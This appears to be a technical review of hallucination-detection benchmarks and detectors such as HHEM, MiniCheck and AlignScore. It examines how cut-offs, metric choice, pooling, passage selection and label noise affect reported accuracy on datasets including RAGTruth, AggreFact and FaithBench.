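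SummaC is both a benchmark and a detector. Laban and colleagues built the benchmark from the six largest sets of labelled summaries, with 5,212 summaries in the test portion. The share of summaries that are consistent with their articles varies widely between sets; it is 91% in SummEval but only 7% in Polytope. AggreFact combines nine sets of the same kind, five of which are also in SummaC, so good scores on both benchmarks are not independent evidence that a detector works. Researchers mostly use AggreFact's SOTA ("state of the art") subset, which keeps only the summaries by the best models of the time.

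The company Newsbreak and the University of Illinois released RAGTruth at the end of 2023. It has almost 18,000 responses, and a response counts as hallucinated if the annotators marked any words in it as unsupported. Its test set has 2,700 responses, divided equally among the three tasks and the six LLMs. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report in *Grounding Probes* that hallucination rates in the test set range from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B.

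LLM-AggreFact comes from *MiniCheck* and has about 13,000 test examples. It includes AggreFact-SOTA and TofuEval, along with sentences from search engines' answers and claims that people wrote for Wikipedia. The average source is about 100 words long in some datasets and over 1,800 in another. Partly supported claims count as unsupported. *MiniCheck* leaves out datasets in which an LLM had inserted errors on request, because the benchmark was meant to contain errors that LLMs make by accident. It also leaves out a set of biographies because the labellers might have checked claims against different articles from the ones a detector would receive.

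### HHEM-1.0's launch scores

In Vectara's tests, HHEM-1.0 had an AUC of 0.872 on TRUE and a balanced accuracy of 0.764 on SummaC. It scored higher on both measures than the four other detectors Vectara tested. TrueTeacher, which is about 60 times as large, scored 0.864 and 0.739.

The TRUE figure leaves out FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS because Vectara had trained HHEM-1.0 on them. A detector may have memorised examples from its training. Even when the test examples are new, it may have learned the habits of the dataset's writers, such as the ways they usually alter a claim, which won't help it judge an LLM's summary.

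The 0.872 score may include PAWS. Vectara's model card lists FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS as removed, but its launch post mentions only the first two and counts nine remaining datasets. Both documents give the same score, and removing another dataset would normally change the average, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

HHEM-1.0's overall lead on TRUE came from text other than summaries. On the five summary datasets, which matter most for its purpose, its AUC was 0.850, behind TrueTeacher (0.868) and AlignScore (0.854).

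For the SummaC result, Vectara picked a separate cut-off for each of the six datasets, using SummaC's validation examples, as Laban and colleagues had done. Accuracy may be lower at the standard cut-off of 0.5. HHEM-1.0's lead over AlignScore is also no larger than the difference between two laboratories' results for the same detector. Laban and colleagues reported 74.4% for their own detector on this benchmark, while Vectara's run of it gave 72.4%. Vectara couldn't reproduce AlignScore's published scores either.

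### Training and testing on RAGTruth

HHEM-2.1-Open's training data included RAGTruth's training set, so its score on RAGTruth's test set measures in-domain performance, meaning performance on text much like the training data. The two sets contain different responses, but the same six LLMs wrote them for the same three tasks, and the annotators followed the same rules.

Vectara reports a balanced accuracy of 64.4% for HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's summaries, up from 53.4% for HHEM-1.0. On AggreFact-SOTA, the newer model does slightly worse, at 76.6% against 78.9%. Vectara points out that AggreFact-SOTA's summaries come from older models. But RAGTruth is also closer to HHEM-2.1-Open's training data, so these two results don't show how much of the gain on RAGTruth comes from progress on modern text and how much from in-domain training.

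HHEM-2.1-Open also beat HHEM-1.0 on a third dataset, TofuEval's council meetings, where Tamber and colleagues measured 69.4% for the newer model and 56.5% for the older one, so the improvement is not confined to RAGTruth. Some of the gain may come from the newer model's longer input limit, since the transcripts average over 900 words and HHEM-1.0 can take only about 400. Vectara's training data is also confidential, so no one outside the company can rule out that it included similar meetings.

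Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments suggest that a detector's performance drops much more on a new dataset than on responses from a new LLM, at least among LLMs from 2023. Their detector passes the source, question and response through an LLM and reads the LLM's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes along the way. A simple classifier, trained on RAGTruth, turns these numbers into a score. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one LLM's responses from the training data, the detector's AUC on that LLM's responses fell by about 0.02 at most. AUC was 0.10 to 0.17 lower on summaries from HaluEval, a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote false summaries on request, than on RAGTruth's summaries.

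### The choice of cut-off

*MiniCheck* compares detectors on LLM-AggreFact with a fixed cut-off, halfway along each detector's scale, and with a cut-off tuned for each dataset. These are the average balanced accuracies:

| Detector | Fixed cut-off | Tuned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% |
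| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The simpler version of SummaC scores almost six points higher than the trained version with fixed cut-offs, but slightly lower with tuned ones. Tuning also changes how useful MiniCheck's synthetic training data appears to be. Without that data, MiniCheck scores 59.9% with the fixed cut-off and 69.1% with tuned ones. The data therefore adds about 15 points with the fixed cut-off but about 6 with tuned ones, because much of what the model learned from it was where to put the boundary.

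The fixed figure is the better guide for most users, because tuning requires labelled examples from the text being checked. A firm that has just put a chatbot on its website rarely has any.

### F1 or balanced accuracy

Vectara's announcement of HHEM-2.1 led with F1, describing the model as at least 1.5 times better than GPT-3.5 on RAGTruth's summaries and answers. The size of that advantage depends heavily on the measure, as Vectara's figures for the open version show. On the summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open has an F1 of 44.8%, which is 51% higher than GPT-3.5's 29.7%. Its balanced accuracy is 64.4%, only 10% higher than GPT-3.5's 58.5%. Both comparisons use the same predictions, but the relative gap is smaller for balanced accuracy because it rarely drops much below 50%, whereas F1 can fall almost to zero.

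Whether a method appears to work can depend on the measure. Tamber and colleagues ran HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's summaries, first whole and then claim by claim. Claim splitting raised its balanced accuracy from 64.4% to 67.7% but lowered its macro F1 from 67.1% to 56.1%. A summary split into ten claims has ten chances to be flagged, so the detector presumably catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. Because most of the summaries are supported, those false alarms lower macro F1 more than balanced accuracy.

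Precision and recall can also differ widely between two tests of apparently the same judge. In its post on HHEM v2, Vectara quotes the RAGTruth paper's result for GPT-4 as a judge of summaries, which was 82% recall and 47% precision. In its own test, Vectara found 27% recall and 82% precision. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the model between the tests, though a different prompt could also have caused the difference.

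Vectara's model card for HHEM-2.1-Open gives HHEM-1.0 an F1 of 90.47% on AggreFact-SOTA, which is impossible given the recall of 70.81% and precision of 67.27% it also reports. F1 always lies between precision and recall, and these two values give about 69%.

The numbers are probably in the wrong columns. The average of 67.27 and 90.47 is 78.87, which is exactly the balanced accuracy in the same row, so they are probably recall and specificity. The F1 would then be 70.81% and precision about 75%. About 30% of the summaries would be hallucinated, which matches the base rate implied by the row for HHEM-2.1-Open. HHEM-1.0 would still have the higher F1 on these older summaries, but its lead would be 4 points instead of 24.

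### Pooling different tasks

Rathmayr and colleagues' best single detector has an AUROC of 0.894 when all 2,700 of RAGTruth's test responses are ranked together. Its average AUROC across the individual tasks is 0.859.

The pooled figure is higher because the tasks have very different hallucination rates. The lowest is 17.8% and the highest is 64.3%, and the overall rate of 34.9% implies about 22.6% for the remaining task. A program that ignored the text of the responses and gave the worst score to every response from the task with the most hallucinations would have an AUC of 0.50 within each task, the same as guessing. Its AUC across all the tasks pooled would be about 0.73, because a hallucinated response is more likely than a supported one to come from that task.

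A real detector can benefit in the same way if it learns that descriptions of structured data, for example, tend to be less reliable than answers. This helps on RAGTruth, but not for a firm that uses only one kind of response. Rathmayr and colleagues also ran the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck on whole responses, although its developers designed it for single sentences. Its pooled AUC was 0.663, but within the three tasks it ranged from 0.490 to 0.605, which is close to guessing.

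Pooling the six LLMs' responses has a similar effect. The same detector averages 0.857 when Rathmayr and colleagues test it on each LLM separately. LLM-AggreFact avoids the problem by averaging its datasets' scores, though this gives the 358 test claims from Wikipedia as much weight as 3,702 sentences from answers to experts' questions.

### How far labellers agree

All these calculations treat the human label as the truth. Researchers often use Fleiss' kappa to measure how far labellers agree. It is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Laban and colleagues give values of 0.53 for FRANK, 0.65 for CoGenSumm, 0.70 for SummEval and 0.80 for XSumFaith. They give none for Polytope or FactCC because each summary had only one labeller. The FactCC team labelled the test summaries themselves after trying crowd workers, who disagreed too often.

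Most datasets have three labellers per summary, although the CoGenSumm study found that high agreement could take as many as eight. Experts also disagree. For example, *MiniCheck* reports that when three of its developers labelled 80 of their own synthetic examples, their agreement (kappa) was 0.51 on one half and 0.70 on the other.

Dataset makers also have to turn several opinions into one label. Suppose two labellers find nothing wrong with a summary and a third finds an error. FRANK uses the majority opinion, so the summary is labelled consistent. In SummEval, labellers rate consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as consistent only if all three give it a 5, so the same summary would be labelled inconsistent. AggreFact includes both datasets and keeps both rules.

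### One label for a whole summary

A summary is usually defined as hallucinated if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) tested whether people follow this rule when they give a whole summary one label. Five LLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged every sentence in four benchmarks, and the researchers calculated both the minimum of the verdicts, which matches the strict rule, and the mean. If one of three sentences is unsupported, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

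The human labels often correlated better with the mean of an LLM's verdicts than with the minimum. This happened with all five LLMs on two of the benchmarks and with three of the five on the other two. For AggreFact's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the minimum of the largest LLM's verdicts had a correlation of 0.39 with the human labels, and the mean had a correlation of 0.41. Zhang and colleagues use the term "averaging bias" for people's tendency to accept a summary if most of it is right.

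The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least informative about how people label summaries. One is HaluEval, whose labels don't come from human judgements. It labels the summaries that came with the news articles as faithful and ChatGPT's altered versions as hallucinated. The other consists mainly of answers and claims. The annotator who checked a sample of it couldn't judge 54% of the "sentences", many of which were fragments.

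LLM errors could also explain the pattern. If an LLM wrongly flags one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 but the mean changes only a little, so these errors make the minimum look worse. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many errors their argument could tolerate and then checked 492 sentences by hand. For the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the limit is 17.5%, and the five LLMs had error rates of 12% to 16%. However, the check covered only 25 of those summaries, and the 95% confidence intervals have upper ends between 22% and 26%. These are above the limit, although the paper describes the intervals as lying below it.

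Small differences in correlation don't show that the labels are sound. In a simulation of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the difference was only 0.03 when 60% of the labels followed the lenient rule.

Zhang and colleagues got more direct evidence by checking summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five LLMs had flagged at least one sentence. Only 2% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries labelled faithful met this condition, and the annotator agreed that 10 of the 13 flagged sentences were unfaithful. In one, Barcelona are six points clear, whereas in the article their manager is six games away from the title. Other confirmed errors are less serious, such as a leftover link to the latest Manchester United news. The true share of wrong labels is probably higher than this test found, because it could only catch errors that all five LLMs noticed.

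Annotators can still miss errors when they label each sentence separately, as TofuEval's linguists did. Zhang and colleagues split TofuEval's 4,903 sentences into smaller claims and had five LLMs check them. In 13.9% of the sentences that the linguists had passed, all five LLMs rejected at least one claim. A manual check of ten such sentences found errors in four, including a reference to Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. If those ten are typical, about 6% of the passed sentences contain an error.

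Averaging bias would favour detectors that average their sentence scores, such as SummaC and AlignScore. Averaging can hide one bad sentence in a summary. If labellers also pass that summary, a stricter detector that catches the error scores lower than one that misses it.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels, or label noise, limit the score an accurate detector can reach. LLM-AggreFact's test set includes 558 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, about 56 of them labelled "unsupported". Suppose eight of the 502 "supported" labels are wrong. A perfect detector would flag those eight summaries, which would count as false alarms. The detector's specificity would then be 98.4% and its balanced accuracy 99.2%.

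If the eight wrong labels are instead among the 56 "unsupported" ones, the perfect detector would pass those summaries, so its recall would appear to be 86% and its balanced accuracy 93%. The same number of mistakes lowers the maximum score about nine times as much because they fall in the smaller group. When hallucinations are rare, then, missed hallucinations, the kind of mistake that averaging bias produces, lower the maximum score only a little, and far less than wrongly flagged summaries do.

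Label noise also makes detectors look more alike. Let p be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right and q the share of "supported" labels that are right. A perfect detector will then have a measured balanced accuracy of (p + q)/2. If another detector's true balanced accuracy is B and its mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, its measured accuracy will be:

0.5 + (B − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

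With p at 80% and q at 95%, the perfect detector scores 87.5%. A detector with a true accuracy of 80% scores 72.5%, and one with 84% scores 75.5%, so a four-point difference shrinks to three.

Nobody knows p and q for most of these datasets, so it is hard to say how much the detectors could still improve. The best LLM judge in Tamber and colleagues' comparison averaged 77%, and label errors must account for some of the remaining 23 points. Many other cases may have no right answer, because careful readers disagree about what the source implies. FaithBench gives such cases a separate label, but the older test sets allow only yes or no.

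The limit applies to a detector that judges responses correctly. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can score above it. Random slips can't be learned, but a detector trained and tested on RAGTruth may learn its annotators' consistent habits. For example, one RAGTruth response states that a Skype username can be used to find someone's IP address. The source passages explain only how to find the username, yet the response is labelled "supported", so a detector scores better by passing it than by flagging it.

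## Do detectors built on older summaries work on summaries by newer models?

The model card for HHEM-2.1-Open compares four detectors on two sets of news summaries. AggreFact-SOTA has summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, models that researchers had trained specifically to summarise news. RAGTruth's summaries come from six general-purpose LLMs of 2023. All four detectors do worse on the newer summaries in Vectara's tests:

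| Detector | Balanced accuracy, AggreFact-SOTA | Balanced accuracy, RAGTruth | Recall, AggreFact-SOTA | Recall, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.87% | 53.36% | 67.27% (with the card's columns corrected) | 9.31% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.55% | 64.42% | 68.48% | 31.86% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 72.19% | 58.49% | 58.48% | 18.14% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 73.78% | 62.62% | 53.03% | 26.96% |

HHEM-1.0 is close to useless on the newer set. Of the 900 summaries in RAGTruth's test set, 204 contain hallucinations. HHEM-1.0 flagged 37 summaries and was right about 19, so it missed 185 hallucinated summaries. HHEM-2.1-Open flagged 86 and was right about 65, so it missed 139. Both raised few false alarms (18 and 21 among the 696 supported summaries), so most of their errors were hallucinated summaries that they failed to flag.

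GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no special training on older summaries, yet their scores fall by 14 and 11 points, similar to the 12-point fall for HHEM-2.1-Open. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from the test sets rather than from HHEM itself, although HHEM-1.0 falls about twice as much as the others.

### How the two test sets differ

AggreFact-SOTA's test set has 558 summaries in the one-sentence style of XSum and 559 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Vectara's percentages imply that 330 of these 1,117 summaries are hallucinated. Only about 56 of the 330 are CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which leaves about 274 hallucinated XSum summaries, or 49% of the XSum half.

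This makes AggreFact-SOTA easier than it looks. A program that flagged every XSum summary and passed all the others, without reading the articles, would catch 83% of the hallucinated summaries and pass 64% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 73%, not far below HHEM-1.0's 79%. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced AggreFact, found that detectors tend to give XSum summaries lower scores even when the article supports them. The paper didn't test HHEM, but if HHEM behaves the same way, some of its accuracy on AggreFact-SOTA comes from recognising the XSum style. That doesn't help on RAGTruth, which has no XSum summaries.

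The newer summaries are also longer, and a smaller part of each one is wrong. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, counted the words that people had marked as hallucinated in several datasets. RAGTruth's summaries average 124 words, and the hallucinated ones contain about 16 unsupported words each. A set of XSum summaries by systems even older than T5 average about 20 words, and roughly half of those words are unsupported. A detector that scores the whole text at once can catch hallucinations much more easily when half the text is wrong. The *Boyhood* summary, with its invented co-writer at the end of a faithful plot description, is much more like those in RAGTruth.

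Tamber and colleagues' results support this explanation. Splitting RAGTruth's summaries into single claims raised HHEM-1.0's balanced accuracy from 53.4% to 66.2%, and that of the larger version of AlignScore from 52.8% to 67.9%. On AggreFact-SOTA, splitting lowered HHEM-1.0's score from 78.9% to 76.0%. Because the articles, summaries and labels stayed the same in each comparison, a good part of HHEM-1.0's trouble with newer summaries must come from judging a long text all at once.

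HHEM-1.0's input limit of about 400 words is a less likely cause. The CNN and Daily Mail articles in RAGTruth average about 650 words, but cutting them short should produce false alarms, and HHEM-1.0 raised hardly any.

The labels follow different rules too. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked anything missing from the source as hallucinated, even if it might be true, such as the name of a local police officer. Two people labelled each response independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained a hallucination. AggreFact combines labels from nine earlier studies, each with its own instructions, and some of those labels are too lenient. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of summaries from two of the older datasets, including SummEval. The reviewers checked 34 SummEval summaries that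 the original labellers had passed but two LLM judges had both flagged, and they sided with the LLMs every time. They could see the LLMs' reasons, which may have swayed them.

RAGTruth isn't a very modern test either. Mistral 7B and the three Llama 2 models wrote 92% of the 1,686 hallucinated summaries in the whole collection, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only 128. A detector's recall on RAGTruth therefore mostly measures how well it catches the mistakes of open models from 2023.

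### Which detectors lose accuracy

Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the summarisation model more cleanly. They used only summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, grouped them by the age of the model, and chose a separate cut-off for each group. Nine detectors, including four ways of prompting ChatGPT, averaged about 10 points lower in balanced accuracy on summaries from the T5, BART and PEGASUS group than on those from the oldest models. The simpler version of SummaC fell from 76.3% to 63.3%. QAFactEval, which turns a summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%.

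Tang and colleagues attribute this to the oldest models making obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, while later models made subtler ones. Most of the labelled summaries were by the oldest models, so a detector could raise its average score by getting better at catching errors that hardly anyone still needed to catch. AggreFact-SOTA was meant to fix this by keeping only the newest summaries, but those are now a few years old, so it has the same problem.

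The pattern did not hold for XSum, so newer models' summaries aren't always harder for detectors. QAFactEval scored 60.5% on the oldest models' summaries and 65.9% on the newest, and the score of SummaC's trained version hardly changed.

Nor do all detectors get worse between AggreFact-SOTA and RAGTruth. These are Tamber and colleagues' balanced accuracies for whole summaries:

| Detector | Parameters | AggreFact-SOTA | RAGTruth |
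|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 72.7% | 52.8% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 77.6% | 61.6% |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o as judge | Undisclosed | 80.4% | 85.1% |

The best detectors have no trouble with RAGTruth, so its hallucinations are not especially hard to find. The poor results come from particular detectors.

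AlignScore and the smaller version of MiniCheck are useful to compare because both are built on RoBERTa and have the same number of parameters. They score about the same on the older summaries, but MiniCheck scores 13 points higher on the newer ones. This is probably partly because MiniCheck was trained on examples in which GPT-4 had removed one piece of evidence from the source. It may also be because AlignScore averages its sentence scores.

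TrueTeacher is 30 times as large as either, but its score still drops 16 points. It was trained on short summaries by T5 models, which resemble those in AggreFact-SOTA, so its size didn't make up for the age of its training data. HHEM-2.1-Open has fewer parameters than HHEM-1.0 but does better on RAGTruth, though it had the advantage of being trained on examples from RAGTruth.

### FaithBench

Neither test set covers the range of LLMs that people were using by 2024. Bao and colleagues, many of them at Vectara, built FaithBench to fill that gap. It has 75 passages, each summarised by the same ten LLMs, making 750 summaries. The LLMs come from eight families and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and small models such as Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B.

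The passages come from Vectara's leaderboard, which took them from older summarisation and fact-checking datasets. Some were written to trick a model. One has two sentences, the first about the song "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and the second about a James Taylor album with the same title. GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every doubtful stretch of text in the summaries and explained why. At least two people read each summary, and usually three. They gave each marked stretch one of three labels, and a summary with nothing marked counted as "consistent":

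| Label | Meaning | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | People may differ over whether it is a hallucination | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
| Benign | Unsupported, but true or reasonable | President Biden visited Japan | Joe Biden was in Japan |
| Unwanted | Contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither inferable nor known to be true | I ordered a pizza | The pizza is yummy |

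Each summary then received the worst label that any annotator had given to any part of it. Under this strict rule, about two-thirds of the summaries count as "unwanted" or "questionable".

Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.749 for "consistent" and "unwanted" alone. Adding "benign" as a third class lowered it to 0.679, and adding "questionable" instead lowered it to 0.582. These figures were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, so even specialists miss some hallucinations until a colleague points them out.

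To test detectors, Bao and colleagues counted "unwanted" and "questionable" summaries as hallucinated and the rest as supported. These are some of the results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Used to choose the passages? |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS, which has GPT-4o check single claims | 62.31% | Not in this form |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.17% | No |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.18% | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1 (commercial) | 55.27% | No |
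| MiniCheck, DeBERTa version | 55.21% | No |
| TrueTeacher | 52.87% | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.98% | Yes |
| AlignScore, large version | 51.96% | No |
| HHEM-1.0 | 48.70% | No |

HHEM-2.1-Open scored two percentage points better than guessing. That score and its macro F1 of 33.03% imply that it caught about 9% of the hallucinated summaries and passed about 95% of the supported ones. By the same calculation, the commercial HHEM-2.1 caught about 17% of the hallucinated summaries.

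For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were summaries with serious ("unwanted") hallucinations that the detector classified as consistent. The proportion is high partly because of the mix of summaries in FaithBench. If a program classified every summary as consistent, about 85% of its errors would be of this kind. MiniCheck's errors were more mixed because it flagged more summaries and raised more false alarms.

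Removing borderline cases barely changed HHEM's low score. Tamber and colleagues dropped the "benign" and "questionable" summaries and used the annotators' majority label instead of the worst one. On the remaining 396 "unwanted" and 203 "consistent" summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6%. Splitting the summaries into claims, however, helped it considerably.

Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some of FaithBench's labels are wrong, but probably too few to explain results this close to guessing. An LLM judge, o3-mini, reached 84% when they showed it the human labels for the other nine summaries of the same passage. It may have picked up the annotators' habits, but it couldn't have done so well if the labels were mostly noise.

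### How much the choice of passages matters

A more serious limitation of FaithBench is that its summaries are not a random sample. Bao and colleagues didn't want specialists to spend time on hallucinations that software could already find, so they ran five detectors on the leaderboard's summaries: HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, another entailment model called True-NLI, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as judges. They kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries.

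This choice pushes the five detectors' scores towards 50%. When they split three to two over a summary, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% or 40%. A better group of detectors would split less often, but would have the same average on a three-to-two split. The test mostly leaves out the easy summaries, which all five judge correctly.

HHEM can therefore score 52% on FaithBench and much higher on ordinary summaries. If the detectors disagreed about one summary in five, and HHEM was right about 52% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 86%. The real proportions may be quite different, but we can't tell from FaithBench alone how often HHEM is wrong in normal use. Bao and colleagues warn that even the rankings of detectors may not hold for summaries in general.

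The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, though. HHEM-1.0, AlignScore and MiniCheck had no part in choosing the passages, and they scored between 49% and 56%. Later detectors have not done much better. Xu and colleagues tested their own HAD models and the smaller version of Lynx, and the best result was 57.74%. (They list HHEM-2.1-Open at 55.68%, a figure copied from an earlier version of the FaithBench paper. The published version has 51.98%.) The selection doesn't automatically lower the scores of detectors outside the original five, but they are still tested on unusually hard summaries.

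HHEM-2.1-Open also passes most bad summaries on RAGTruth, where its recall is 32% and its specificity 97%. Nobody chose RAGTruth's summaries for being difficult, so FaithBench's selection of difficult summaries does not explain this tendency either. For ordinary LLM summaries of news, 32% is a better estimate of the model's recall than FaithBench's 9%. Its recall may be lower on text from outside RAGTruth, because it trained on examples similar to RAGTruth's.

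Huang and Lane tested a version of Llama 2 that the RAGTruth team had trained on its own data. Its F1 for finding hallucinated sentences was 0.845 on RAGTruth's summaries and only 0.349 on FaithBench's. Much of this drop comes from how they calculate the score. They average F1 over all summaries, and their figures imply that a detector gets an F1 of 1 when it flags nothing in a summary without hallucinations. A program that never flagged anything would then score about 0.77 on RAGTruth, where most summaries have no hallucinations, and far less on FaithBench, where most have some.

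The paper also found that the Llama 2 detector predicted low hallucination rates on every set of summaries, whatever the true rate, because it had learned low rates from RAGTruth. GPT-5-mini, prompted as a judge and allowed to reason first, had scores that varied much less, with 0.569 on RAGTruth and 0.493 on FaithBench. HHEM-2.1-Open may flag so few summaries for the same reason as the Llama 2 detector.

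### Summaries by models from 2025 and 2026

Very few tests use summaries by LLMs released since FaithBench. SHAM-Bench appeared in October 2026, but it combines existing datasets, and its newest summaries come from FaithBench. No version of HHEM seems to have a published score on human-labelled summaries by models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest available test is VeriGray, which Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They reused passages and summaries from FaithBench and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled every sentence, with a separate label for sentences that are true but need outside knowledge to confirm. For example, one passage mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six Masters titles,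 which a reader can confirm only by knowing that the Masters champion receives a green jacket.

About 9% of the sentences fell into this category. Ding and colleagues left them out when they calculated balanced accuracy, along with ambiguous sentences and those that state no facts:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
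| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 61.7% | 37.0% | 34.8% |
| Lynx, 70 billion parameters | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |

The trained detectors miss most of the unsupported sentences, as HHEM does on RAGTruth. MiniCheck's low score is surprising after its 79.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, especially since it was designed to check single sentences. Large general-purpose LLMs don't necessarily do better, since DeepSeek-V3 found even fewer of the unsupported sentences than MiniCheck.

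GPT-5's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because it was one of five LLMs that Ding and colleagues used to flag possible labelling mistakes for the annotators to review. The passages also come from FaithBench, so earlier detectors found them difficult, although Ding and colleagues did not select the new summaries for disagreement between detectors. The scores combine old and new summaries, so they don't show whether detectors do worse on GPT-5's summaries than on GPT-3.5's.

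A detector's flags are also less reliable when the summarising model hallucinates less often. In VeriGray, about 15% of sentences were unfaithful overall, compared with 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. If MiniCheck's recall and specificity were the same on GPT-5's sentences as on the whole set, about a third of the GPT-5 sentences it flagged would be unfaithful, compared with 55% of flagged sentences overall.

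## Does a summarisation detector work on answers, reports from data and cited claims?

A detector built for summaries might also work on other kinds of text, because the task seems to be the same. *MiniCheck* points out that summarisation, RAG and citation checking all involve checking a statement against a document. A help-desk answer should follow from the help pages, a hotel description from the hotel's database record, and a claim with a citation from the cited paper.

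An answer such as "Yes, within 30 days" can't be checked without knowing what the customer asked, and HHEM has no separate input for the question. Structured data can be a problem because a database record may consist of field names and values, such as "outdoor seating: false", which are unlike the sentences in NLI data. A cited sentence may contain three facts when its source supports only two of them.

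Missing context doesn't seem to hurt detectors much, at least on longer answers. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite sentences so that they made sense on their own. GPT-4 changed 57% of the sentences in one set of long answers, compared with 33% in summaries of interviews. But AlignScore's average accuracy stayed the same after the rewriting, and that of the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck fell by 0.6 points. What "it" or "this method" refers to may be clear enough from the source, which is about the same subject, but that wouldn't help with an answer that just says "yes".

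### Answers to questions

RAGTruth's test set has 900 answers to everyday questions, and 160 of them contain hallucinations. The balanced accuracies below come from Vectara's model card, and the counts can be calculated from the card's other percentages.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated answers caught (of 160) | False alarms (of 740) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 52.58% | 26 | 82 |
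| HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.28% | 87 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 56.16% | 29 | 43 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 74.11% | 91 | 64 |

HHEM-1.0 did little better than chance on RAGTruth's answers. It flagged 108 as hallucinated and was right about 26 of them (24%), while picking answers at random would have been right about 18% of the time. The other 82 were false alarms, whereas it flagged almost nothing on RAGTruth's summaries. Its short input limit probably doesn't explain the poor result on answers, because Rathmayr and colleagues note that summarisation has the longest sources of RAGTruth's three tasks.

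On RAGTruth's question-answering task, HHEM-2.1-Open scores 22 points higher than HHEM-1.0, and 10 points higher than it does on RAGTruth's summaries. GPT-4 also scores 11 points higher on the answers than on the summaries, so the answers may simply be easier to check.

HHEM-2.1-Open may do better than HHEM-1.0 on answers because it learned a more general notion of support that transfers to them, or because Vectara added answers to the training data. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, since Vectara trained the newer model on RAGTruth's training set, which includes answers of the same kind. The 74.28% therefore measures performance on a task the model was trained for, so it doesn't show how well a detector trained only on summaries would do.

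A detector could also learn from RAGTruth's answers to flag long ones, because they are more often hallucinated. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone ranks the answers with an AUC of 0.712, but is close to chance on summaries and descriptions of data (0.515 and 0.482). Their own detector didn't rely much on length. When they compared only responses of similar length, its AUC across all three tasks fell from 0.894 to 0.881. Nobody seems to have run this check on HHEM.

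Other experiments by Rathmayr and colleagues provide some evidence for both explanations. They trained their detector on RAGTruth alone and tested it on HaluEval, where ChatGPT had written false answers on request. Its AUC was between 0.837 and 0.943, depending on which LLM's hidden states it used. For three of the four LLMs, the AUC was higher than on RAGTruth's own answers. So a detector trained on one set of answers can work on another, though errors made on request may be easier to spot.

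In another comparison, they replaced RAGTruth's 15,090 training responses with up to 428,619 question-answering examples that had no source text and no human labels. The AUC on RAGTruth fell by 0.16 to 0.24. Some technical settings also changed, and accounting for the largest of these changes reduces the drop to between 0.08 and 0.21. The 15,090 matching examples were still much more useful than a far larger number that didn't match the task.

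### Descriptions written from data

RAGTruth's third task is to describe a business from its record on Yelp, a review site. The record is in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. Vectara's card gives scores for summaries and answers but not for these descriptions, and no version of HHEM seems to have a published score on them elsewhere. The open model and the test set are free to download, so anyone could test it on them.

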